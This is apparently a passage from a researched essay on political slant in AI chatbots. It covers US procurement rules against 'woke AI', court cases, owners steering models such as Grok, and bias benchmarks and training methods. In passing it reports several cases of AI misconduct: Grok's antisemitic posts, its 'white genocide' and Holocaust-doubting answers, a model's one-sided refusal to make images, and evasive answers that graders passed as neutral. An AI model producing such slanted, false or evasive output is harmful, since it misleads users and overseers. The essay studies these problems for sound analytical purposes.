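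Owners may influence slant less than audiences do. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro scored American daily newspapers by how closely their language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, and papers adjusted their slant to match. Readers' preferences explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. If chatbots work the same way, companies will compete to agree with their customers, whatever their owners believe. The market as a whole might look balanced, but only in the way that Convovo's results were.

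Martin and McCrain found a larger role for owners in *Local News and National Politics* (2019), a study of local television stations that the Sinclair group bought. Compared with other stations in the same cities, these stations moved their coverage to the right and gave more time to national politics at the expense of local politics. They lost only a few viewers. The two studies don't really conflict, because Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers in different places, while Martin and McCrain followed the same stations through a change of owner.

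Grok is more like the television stations. Its owner can change the politics of an existing product overnight, and its users may have chosen it because it was already on X. If they stay after such a change, as most of Sinclair's viewers did, they may not have noticed it, and they haven't chosen a right-leaning source the way a subscriber to an openly Republican newspaper did.

A counterweight can balance the answers a person gets if they put the same question to both models and the two lean in opposite directions on it by similar amounts. Models that lean in opposite directions on average can still agree on a particular question, such as the death penalty. For someone who uses only the counterweight, it replaces one slant with another, and if they chose it because they already agreed with it, it moves them further from people who chose differently. An owner who relies on the two models offsetting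 each other therefore needs evidence of how many of his users also consult a rival. Torba's advertising for Arya works against this balancing, because a chatbot sold on its right-wing answers will mostly attract people who already agree with them.

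## The United States order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets conditions on the large language models that federal agencies buy. The government is a customer rather than an owner, so it doesn't train the models or write the system prompts that the public gets. A company that doesn't want federal business can ignore the conditions. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

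### What the order requires

Trump argues for the order by saying that building "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model can make its output less accurate. He singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and calls it an "existential threat to reliable AI". His definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which would make any model less accurate. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which could cover a model that merely explains what sociologists mean by those terms.

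He gives three examples without naming the models:

- One model, evidently Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures.
- Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races.
- A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The pictures of popes were factually wrong, the refusal treated similar requests unequally, and the answer about misgendering was a bad moral judgement. None of these examples involves taxes, health care or the death penalty, where researchers have measured a political lean. Two involve pictures, although the order's conditions apply to models that produce natural language. Trump could have cited stronger evidence, since Rozado had published his tests of 24 chatbots the year before.

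Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

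A company can meet the requirement to be open about its judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a company breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of taking the model out of service. Nobody can use the order to sue the government, including a citizen or rival company that thinks an agency has bought a slanted model.

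### How far it is a rebalancing claim

Like the rebalancing argument, the order rests on the premises that models have a slant and that people put it there. Trump writes of biases that developers build in and of a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements". But on paper his position is more modest than Musk's, because he doesn't ask any company to move its model to the right, offset its rivals or match public opinion.

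DEI is the only ideology the order names, though, and the people behind it made clear that they had left-wing bias in mind. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, said "really DEI is the main one". At the signing, Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. As defenders can point out, "such as" introduces an example, so an agency could apply the same sentence to a right-wing dogma, and governments often name the problem that prompted a rule. But an official deciding which models to question has three examples of left-wing bias to guide him and none of right-wing bias.

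Neither principle specifies a baseline, so a purchasing officer judging an answer about the death penalty can't tell from the order whether to compare it with American opinion or with the practice of most countries. The truth-seeking principle helps only where the evidence settles the question.

The word "intentionally" also limits how far the order can address the political lean researchers have measured. Most of that lean probably came from training text and from raters who had no political aim. If so, OpenAI could sell a model that gives left-only answers to most contested questions without breaking the ban on intentional judgments. An official could instead rely on the order's broader demand that models be neutral, regardless of what caused the lean. If applied strictly, that demand would rule out most of the models in the Washington Post's test, though Gemini would be the most likely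 exception.

### What the order implies for owners who steer

The ban on intentional judgments applies much more clearly to counter-steering. An owner who makes his model favour conservative conclusions has intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, even if he means to cancel an opposite lean. The order has no exception for restoring balance. Read impartially, it forbids him to sell that model to an agency unless the user asks for the judgment or can readily see it.

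Whether the exception covers Grok's political judgments depends on what xAI disclosed. In July 2025 xAI published its instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, so users could arguably see that judgment, though few people look up a chatbot's instructions before asking it something. The discarded lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were not in its published prompts, so the exception wouldn't have covered any political judgment in them. An owner who trains a preference into the model would have to disclose it in some other document, because the prompts wouldn't show it.

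It is less clear whether disclosure excuses an openly partisan model. Gab advertises Arya as right-wing, so its politics should not surprise users, but it would be odd to call it a "nonpartisan tool". The order says the second principle includes a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which suggests that openness is enough. If so, an openly progressive model would also qualify, which Trump probably did not intend.

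The ban also covers only what agencies buy, so it does little to stop owners from steering the models they offer the public. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses had no political instructions when the New York Times tested it. xAI could sell agencies a version like that and keep steering the one on X.

Critics have already tried to use the order against Grok. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy describes the attempt in a Lawfare article, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Her organisation and others warned the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, that buying Grok violated the order. They cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and responses that appeared to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust. By March 2026 the administration had taken no action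 and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform with more than 3 million users.

Hickok is a party to the complaint, and the inaction may have a legal reason. xAI signed its 18-month government contract in September 2025, before the OMB issued its rules, and agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable. But officials could still have asked xAI for an explanation. The truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, and casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll breaches it more clearly than a one-sided answer on taxes would.

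### From the order to contracts

Russell Vought, the OMB's director, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI", so it names no ideology. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the OMB extends it.

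The memo relies on vendors' documents. For every language model it buys, an agency must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also request the results of bias tests, for which Vought suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics. He sets no pass mark. Most models scored high on such pairs in Anthropic's test, but a model could do so and still lean left on ordinary questions.

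Vought required agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy later wrote one of the clearest definitions of neutrality so far. The contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers both accidental and deliberate bias, in either direction. A vendor must test for bias and correct it at its own expense, or risk losing payment. The clause doesn't apply to the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, and the department promised them separate guidance.

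The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, moved in the opposite direction after starting with a stricter text. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, brought back DEI as the example of a dogma. It kept the ban on intentional partisan judgments but dropped the exception for judgments that users can see. It also barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Fisher and colleagues list declining to answer as one way to approximate neutrality, and ChatGPT does this when people ask whom to vote for. A vendor with a policy of declining such questions might have broken GSA's rules by trying to stay neutral.

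GSA published a second draft on 17 June. According to a comparison of the drafts in Mondaq, it prohibited vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings, all of which an owner can also use to steer a model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA also limited decommissioning costs and gave vendors a chance to fix a problem before losing the contract. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected, and the principles were among their complaints, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

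The version GSA issued on 28 September drops most of this, including the ban on partisan judgments. As quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government reserves the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft, and to suspend a model at any time.

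The table compares how five of these texts would treat an owner who uses a public system prompt to steer his model to the right.

| Text | Rule on political judgments | Is steering through a published prompt allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | None that are intentional; DEI is the named example | Arguably, if users can readily see the prompt |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Arguably, on the same condition |
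| GSA draft, March 2026 | None that are intentional; DEI is named again | No |
| Energy Department clause, spring 2026 | No favouring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No, unless the user asks for that perspective |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | The clause doesn't forbid it, but the government may test and suspend the model |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the September text with "Hallelujah". She told FedScoop, in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes reflect how unworkable the principles were, technically and contractually. But the order is still in force, so agencies still have to buy compliant models. GSA can still ask vendors for documents about the "unbiased AI principles", a term its clause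 no longer defines.

The financial threat has also shrunk, because GSA now limits a vendor's liability for decommissioning to 25% of the value of the affected order. Hickok reports that xAI charges $0.42 per agency for Grok. On an order at that price, a vendor could owe at most about ten cents. Losing access to government customers would matter much more.

### The Pentagon's rules of October 2026

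The Defense Department has kept the principles that GSA mostly removed. In guidance dated 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded staff that compliance with the order is mandatory and gave them template language for contracts (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). If an official sends written notice that an answer seems to break the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Under the guidance, staff should treat the terms as material, which gives the department grounds to act if the contractor refuses to correct a violation.

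Local offices can adapt the templates to each purchase. This flexibility makes sense for a department that buys both office chatbots and software for analysing maintenance records, but it could also lead two offices to judge the same model differently. In *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, Lyskawa (2026) reported in November that the broad wording could lead to uneven treatment and deter smaller contractors.

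In January 2026 the department's leadership had already ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion in buying AI. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for "such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The criticism seems fair, because researchers who have worked on the problem for years still disagree about the baseline.

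By mid-November GSA's clause was in effect for new contracts, and GSA had scheduled 6 November for adding it to the long-term contracts through which agencies order commercial products, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House science official, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but no agency appears to have announced that it had ended a contract, or charged a vendor for decommissioning, because of a breach of the principles.

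### Arguments for and against the conditions

The simplest defence of the order is that buyers may insist on accurate products, and few people would want an agency to pay for a model that invents history. Supporters can add that taxpayers of all political views fund government software and shouldn't have to pay for a slant. Civil servants must also serve people whatever their politics, and a slanted model could affect their work without their noticing. Chen and colleagues found that naming a right-wing party as the author of a motion reduced models' support for it. A similar effect could distort an agency's summary of public comments if the model sees which organisation sent each one.

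This is a good argument for testing models on the work that agencies give them. It is a weaker argument for applying the neutrality principle to work with no political content. Vought himself mentions tools that summarise cybersecurity incidents, for which he thinks truth-seeking is likely to matter more than neutrality. The taxpayer argument also applies whichever way a model leans, so an administration that relies on it has to examine Grok as carefully as it examines ChatGPT.

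Critics mostly object to the vagueness. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends, according to Axios. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop in reference to GSA's tests that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials might label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company.

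Supporters could reply that contracts often contain broad terms, and that the Energy Department has shown how to write a narrower one. Its clause is an improvement, but any wording would still require someone to judge which viewpoints the evidence has ruled out. For example, a model that denies that vaccines cause autism puts a viewpoint at a disadvantage, which the clause literally forbids. Any other answer would violate the requirement to be accurate.

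The disclosure route should reduce the pressure on companies by letting them publish a judgment instead of removing it, but only if officials accept what they read. The official who receives the document also decides whether to buy the model, and his superiors have said that DEI is the main problem. A company might well delete a reasonable instruction about racial stereotypes rather than risk his objection.

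Hickok has nearly the opposite complaint, that the government demands too little. Vendors supply their own test scores, can give generic answers in their documents, and often receive users' complaints themselves. She points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, acknowledged political bias in a later card without detailing what it had done about it, and didn't use the word "bias" in the card for Grok 4.1. If the government accepts documents like these, agencies can't learn much from them about a model's politics.

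Government testing would answer Hickok's objection but strengthen McSherry's. Under GSA's March draft, the government could use its own benchmarks and did not have to show companies the questions or the method. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a company could train its model to pass a test it had seen. But if an administration with strong views about ideology ran a secret test of "ideological content" in place of vendors' self-grading, nobody could check its grading.

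### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the difference that buying makes

The government's role as a customer also matters under the Constitution. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media companies moderate posts, after politicians in both states accused the platforms of silencing conservatives. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged both laws.

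In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered the full range of things the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a mix it preferred. She wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Kagan agreed that people are right to want access to a wide range of views, but said the government may not provide it by changing what private speakers say.

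This rejects the rebalancing argument when a government applies it to other people's speech. The rejection didn't depend on whether the platforms were biased. A law ordering every chatbot company to correct a left lean would face the same objection if a chatbot's answers count as the company's speech.

It is unsettled whether the free speech protection discussed in *Moody*, which was about feeds of posts that people had written, extends to AI models. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company's decisions would have the same protection if it left them to an AI system, because the link to a human choice might be too weak. That link is stronger when an owner installs a political lean on purpose than when the lean is accidental, so counter-steering may be easier to defend as free speech than the lean it is meant to correct. But to use that defence, the owner has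 to say that the model expresses his views, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he is restoring balance and imposing no view.

Buying is different because the government is deciding how to spend its own money. An agency that orders a history textbook can ask for one without errors, and the publisher remains free to print whatever it likes for everyone else. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out limits to this power when Trump signed the order. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS. The Court objected that the requirement controlled what the organisations said outside the work the government was paying for.

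Executive Order 14319 mostly stays within the limit, since its conditions apply to the model an agency buys. That limit is harder to maintain with language models than with textbooks. A company can give an agency a separate system prompt at almost no cost, without changing the public version. But retraining is expensive, so a company that has to change the model itself may prefer to sell the changed model to everyone. The government would then have changed what millions of private users read without regulating anything. Trump seemed to welcome a wider effect when he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, but companies may refuse because his encouragement isn't a contract term.

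### Whether the order changed any model

Most of the models in the Washington Post's test still leaned left in June 2026, eleven months after Trump signed the order, but this doesn't show that the order failed. GSA's clause didn't take effect until October, so few companies can have had much contractual reason to change their models by June. The Post also tested publicly available models, and agencies may have had different versions. Above all, nobody knows how the models would have answered without the order. GPT-5.5's lean of 77 points could mean that the order had no effect, or that it reduced a larger lean.

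Movement to the right wouldn't prove that the order had worked either. The clearest example is Grok, but xAI made its July 2025 changes one to three weeks before Trump signed the order. Meta had announced that April that it was trying to remove a left lean from Llama. Both companies may have been responding to the same political climate as the White House, or in xAI's case to Musk.

A better test would put the same questions to versions of each model from before and after the order, and compare companies that sell to the government with companies that are unlikely to, such as DeepSeek. If OpenAI's lean fell and DeepSeek's did not, the order would be one plausible cause. Researchers would also need access to the versions that agencies use, but Hickok notes that the public can't see them or the results of any government tests of them. The Pentagon's notices of non-compliant answers could help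 if published, because they would show which answers officials count as ideological and whether any of those favour the right.

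## Who may correct a model, and under what conditions

Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot gives only left-wing arguments on four in ten contested questions, and that it should present both sides' cases. That agreement doesn't entitle the owner to make the correction however he likes. A grocer should adjust a scale that reads wrong, but even customers who think he is honest would want him to use a standard weight and let an inspector check the result, rather than adjust it by feel.

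### What owners can say for themselves

An owner can reply that a chatbot is more like a newspaper than a scale. Newspaper owners endorse candidates without asking anyone's permission, and under the reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice*, American courts might protect an owner's choices about a chatbot too. This is a strong argument against a law that bans steering. Even Stray and colleagues, who want neutral models, accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. They claim only that the public also needs some widely used models that people on all sides trust.

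A legal right to publish something doesn't make it balanced, since the same right would protect a model that praised one party in every answer. People can also publish an opinionated chatbot without changing the answers that everyone else gets. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. A conservative magazine could run a conservative chatbot on those terms while Claude's default stayed the same.

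Owners can also point out that users are free to leave. Switching chatbots is easy, so a company that annoys people with its politics will probably lose some of them. But people leave over a slant only if they notice it, and in the experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, barely half of those with a biased model noticed the bias. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. An extra caveat about one side's claim is usually defensible by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers, and most users see only their own. Some users also can't easily leave, such as an official whose department supplies a single chatbot.

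Honesty is probably the most appealing ground for steering a model. If every model leans, a company that admits its lean treats users better than one that claims to be neutral. That seems right, but it supports disclosure, which doesn't require steering. OpenAI could publish GPT-5.5's lean without changing the model. The argument also fails for an owner who steers his model and then advertises the result as the truth, because he is no more open about its lean than his rivals are about theirs.

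### Why a difference of degree can matter

Defenders of steering often argue that every developer shapes its model, so an owner who steers differs from the rest only in degree. They are right that every developer shapes its model. Shaping ranges from filtering spam out of the training text to dictating an answer on abortion, with many steps in between, such as selecting newspapers, telling raters to prefer polite answers, or telling the model to distrust the media. Nobody can name the exact step at which shaping a model becomes imposing a view.

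The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the two ends of a spectrum are alike, though. No single minute separates day from night, but drivers still know to turn on their headlights at midnight. Differences of degree can also matter morally. A teacher influences pupils both by choosing their textbooks and by marking down essays he disagrees with, but parents have much more reason to complain about the marking.

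An owner who argues that all shaping of a model is equally acceptable can't consistently complain that other developers went too far. If all shaping is equally acceptable, so is whatever OpenAI's staff did to ChatGPT, and Musk had no reason to object to it.

Developers differ in how they decide to change a model's answers, as well as in how much they change them. Suppose two companies add the same conservative arguments to their models' answers on taxes. One is following a published rule that requires arguments from both sides, and a month earlier the same rule led it to add liberal arguments on gun control. The other made the change because its owner disliked an answer. A scale that measures only the amount of shaping would rate the two changes the same. But only the first company has a rule that critics can cite when they object, and that rule sometimes goes against the people who apply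 it.

A defender could answer that nobody elected OpenAI's engineers either. The members of a committee can all share one outlook, and an owner who posts his opinions every day at least lets the public know whom to blame. These are fair points, so any conditions on correcting a model should apply to companies run by committees as well as to those run by one man.

### Six conditions for a correction

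An outsider who sees only the new answers on taxes can't tell which company is correcting its model to match a standard and which to match an opinion. The companies differ in what they do before and after the change, which suggests six conditions.

1. The owner states the standard before he makes the change, so that he can't pick a flattering measure afterwards.
2. People he doesn't control measure the result, because the hostile media effect makes his own impression unreliable.
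3. He treats errors in both directions alike. A real standard will sometimes require him to move the model away from his own opinion, so a long record of corrections that all please him is a bad sign.
4. He discloses the change. Users need to know about it to decide whether to stay, and outsiders need to know to check the other conditions.
5. He says at what point the correction will stop. An owner who is pursuing his own opinion has no reason to stop at the middle.
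6. He keeps a way to reverse the change, since even a sincere correction can go wrong.

None of these requires guessing the owner's motives. The table applies them to xAI's changes to Grok in July 2025, to the federal order (which sets terms for buying models but doesn't itself correct any), and to a company that trains its model for equal treatment and publishes its test (Anthropic is the closest example).

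| Condition | Grok, July 2025 | Federal order | Company with a published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stated beforehand | Partly: the prompt asked for sources from all parties, but Musk's complaints set the targets | Partly: two principles without a baseline | Yes |
| Measurement by others | Only afterwards, by journalists | Partly: vendors mostly supply their own results | Partly: the company grades itself, but outsiders can repeat the test |
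| Errors in both directions | No | On paper, though DEI is the only ideology it names | Yes, because each request has an opposite |
| Disclosure | Partly: the published prompts left out the lines that xAI later blamed | Partly: the public can't see the government's own tests | Partly: the test and system prompt are public, but most of the training isn't |
| Stopping point | None | None | Partly: overshooting lowers the score, but there is no final target |
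| Reversal | Yes, within days | Yes: a president can revoke it | Easy for a prompt; for training, only if the company keeps the earlier model |

Grok does better on these conditions than its reputation suggests, because xAI published most of its instructions and quickly withdrew them when they went wrong. But it fails the two conditions that best distinguish a standard from an opinion, which are correcting left-wing and right-wing bias alike and setting a point at which correction stops. The order's wording also covers right-wing models, but officials have not acted over Grok, so it is unclear whether they apply the order evenly.

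No developer fully meets all six conditions, but the test is still useful because developers fall short by very different amounts and the table shows what each could do next. Some conditions take little effort, since any company can write down its target, announce a change and save the old prompt. How many an owner has to meet depends on what he claims. Disclosure may be enough if he says only that the model expresses his opinions, but he has to meet the other conditions as well if he says he has restored balance.

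A more serious objection is that the conditions delay corrections. While an owner looks for independent testers, a lean that nobody chose stays in place. For urgent faults, the owner can reasonably act first and explain afterwards, as xAI did when it switched off Grok's replies during the antisemitic posts. But correcting a long-standing lean on tax policy can usually wait a few weeks for a test.

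Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good standard. A company could announce a slanted target, hit it exactly and report everything. The conditions make it possible to catch an owner who departs from an agreed baseline, but people still have to argue about what the baseline should be.

### Anthropic's paired requests

An owner can reduce a model's political lean without pushing it towards the opposite side. Anthropic uses what it calls character training, in which it rewards Claude for answers that better match a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking a side. The company says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, and Claude's system prompt now contains similar instructions.

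Anthropic checks the result with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. In one pair, for example, the requests concern Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another model then grades the answers on three measures:

- even-handedness, or whether both answers in a pair have similar depth, engagement and evidence
- opposing perspectives, or whether an answer acknowledges the other side
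- refusals

If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it would get a low score for even-handedness.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", so the company had a commercial reason to look fair. But it also published its test requests and the grader's instructions, which matters more than its motive because anyone can repeat the test. Stray and colleagues call the companies' benchmarks proprietary, which is unfair to Anthropic.

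Having a Claude model grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but not necessarily correctly, because models that learned from similar text may miss the same slants.

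The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. How a grader scores polite evasion can therefore affect a model's score for political fairness.

The comparison with other companies' models wasn't quite equal either. Claude had its system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still scored slightly higher than Claude, so the advantage can't have been decisive.

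Anthropic has continued to report the test for new models. In July 2026 it said Claude Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mainly on requests to argue for a position, where the older model had more often made a fuller case for one side or added disclaimers to only one. With the instructions used on Claude's website, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of answers, up from 59.5%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests and scored within about a percentage point of two earlier models on even-handedness. The company had changed how it processes some answers for grading. This slightly altered the earlier models' scores, so a small rise between reports may come from changes to the test.

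### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show bias. It also describes a separate test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. The neutral question about the border covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. One angry version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the other contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

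GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The questions test whether a model's coverage and reasoning stay the same when the user's tone changes, which Anthropic's pairs don't directly measure.

The company's older models showed the most bias, with scores of up to 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than theirs. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate on angry ones. Angry liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

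These numbers are hard to compare with anyone else's. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so it isn't clear what a score near zero means. The total also combines different kinds of faults, so a model could improve its score by refusing less often without becoming less one-sided. OpenAI grades itself and has published only sample questions and an outline of the grader's instructions, so outsiders can't repeat its test as they can Anthropic's.

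OpenAI also left web search out of the test, even though Convovo's results for Grok suggest that a chatbot's lean can depend on what it finds online. Eight months later, GPT-5.5 leaned left in the Washington Post's test, which suggests that progress on a company's own measure may not show up on someone else's.

### Rewarding equal treatment during training

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, went further and used equal treatment as the goal of training. They paired topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and had a model argue for and against each. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms of some laws and movements.

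They report two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers are framed similarly, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking and one-sided scepticism. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the answers do what the user asked. A model could score well on framing by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by writing propaganda for whoever asks, so it has to do well on both.

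The name of the helpfulness score is misleading, because only the framing score compares the two sides. For helpfulness, the judge grades each answer separately and the researchers average the grades. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone.

For the training itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer on each topic. The model in training wrote its own answer, and Gemini placed it between the samples on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). Gemini also rated how helpful it was. The reward multiplied two numbers:

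reward = balance × helpfulness

The balance score is highest at 3, the midpoint, and falls on both sides. The formula multiplies balance by helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced but unhelpful answer scores zero. On a separate set of questions, answers were rewarded for helpfulness alone. Each set had only about 500 questions.

The method has a built-in stopping point because an answer that moves past the midpoint gets a lower reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, before and after this training, and for four well-known models. The last column shows the results the researchers got when they ran Anthropic's published test themselves.

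| Model | Similar framing | Helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training on about a thousand questions, a small model overtook much larger ones and improved on a test it had not trained for. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce unequal treatment without deciding which side should gain. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, graded framing and helpfulness, so the model didn't simply learn what its training judge rewarded. But the model's framing score after training was still well below 100%.

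Grok's 53% is far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4 in 2025. The versions and settings differ, so the gap may not reflect a change in xAI's politics. Another version, Grok 4.1 Fast, had the best combined framing and helpfulness scores of any existing model in the study, and Grok 4.3 had the worst. Yet Grok 4.3 came first on Vetto's neutrality benchmark and tied with Gemini for the lowest net lean in the Post's test. Owners could cite whichever result they liked, which is a good reason to make them name their standard in advance.

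Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-lowest combined score of the seven existing models in the study. Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness made Claude's framing more similar but its answers less helpful, by roughly the same amount. Telling a model to be balanced may therefore make it more cautious without making it better.

The sample answers are the weakest part of the method. If the left-leaning sample is extreme and the right-leaning one is mild, the midpoint between them will be on the left, and the model will learn to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't yet tried samples written and labelled by people. They also tested only American and Western topics, and only single answers, so they would have missed a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

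Deciding which topics match is also a political judgement. Obama and Reagan held the same office, but a historian who judged them by the same standard might still criticise one more than the other. A model that criticises them equally may therefore be treating the evidence about them unequally.

### Training for two-sided answers

A developer could instead train its model to give both sides on contested questions. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people rated 4% of the balanced answers very poorly, compared with 14% of the answers that argued for one side. When people judged fairness rather than approval, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers that took the reader's own side.

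These figures come from prompting a model rather than training it, but they show that the target is popular. The main complaints were that some balanced answers were unclear or treated a weak view as a serious one. Approval of answers in general also fell when the question was worded angrily, which is when people may most need a fair answer.

Phan and colleagues count presenting both sides without a resolution as a form of excessive caution, but they disagree with Stray and colleagues less than this suggests. Phan and colleagues asked the model to argue for or against something, whereas Stray and colleagues mostly used open questions from Reddit. Someone who asks for a speech against gun control should get that speech, while someone who asks whether gun control works should get the evidence and the main arguments. A good two-sided model has to distinguish these requests, and a developer that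 rewards only one kind of answer will make the model worse at the other.

### Settings for users and rules from the public

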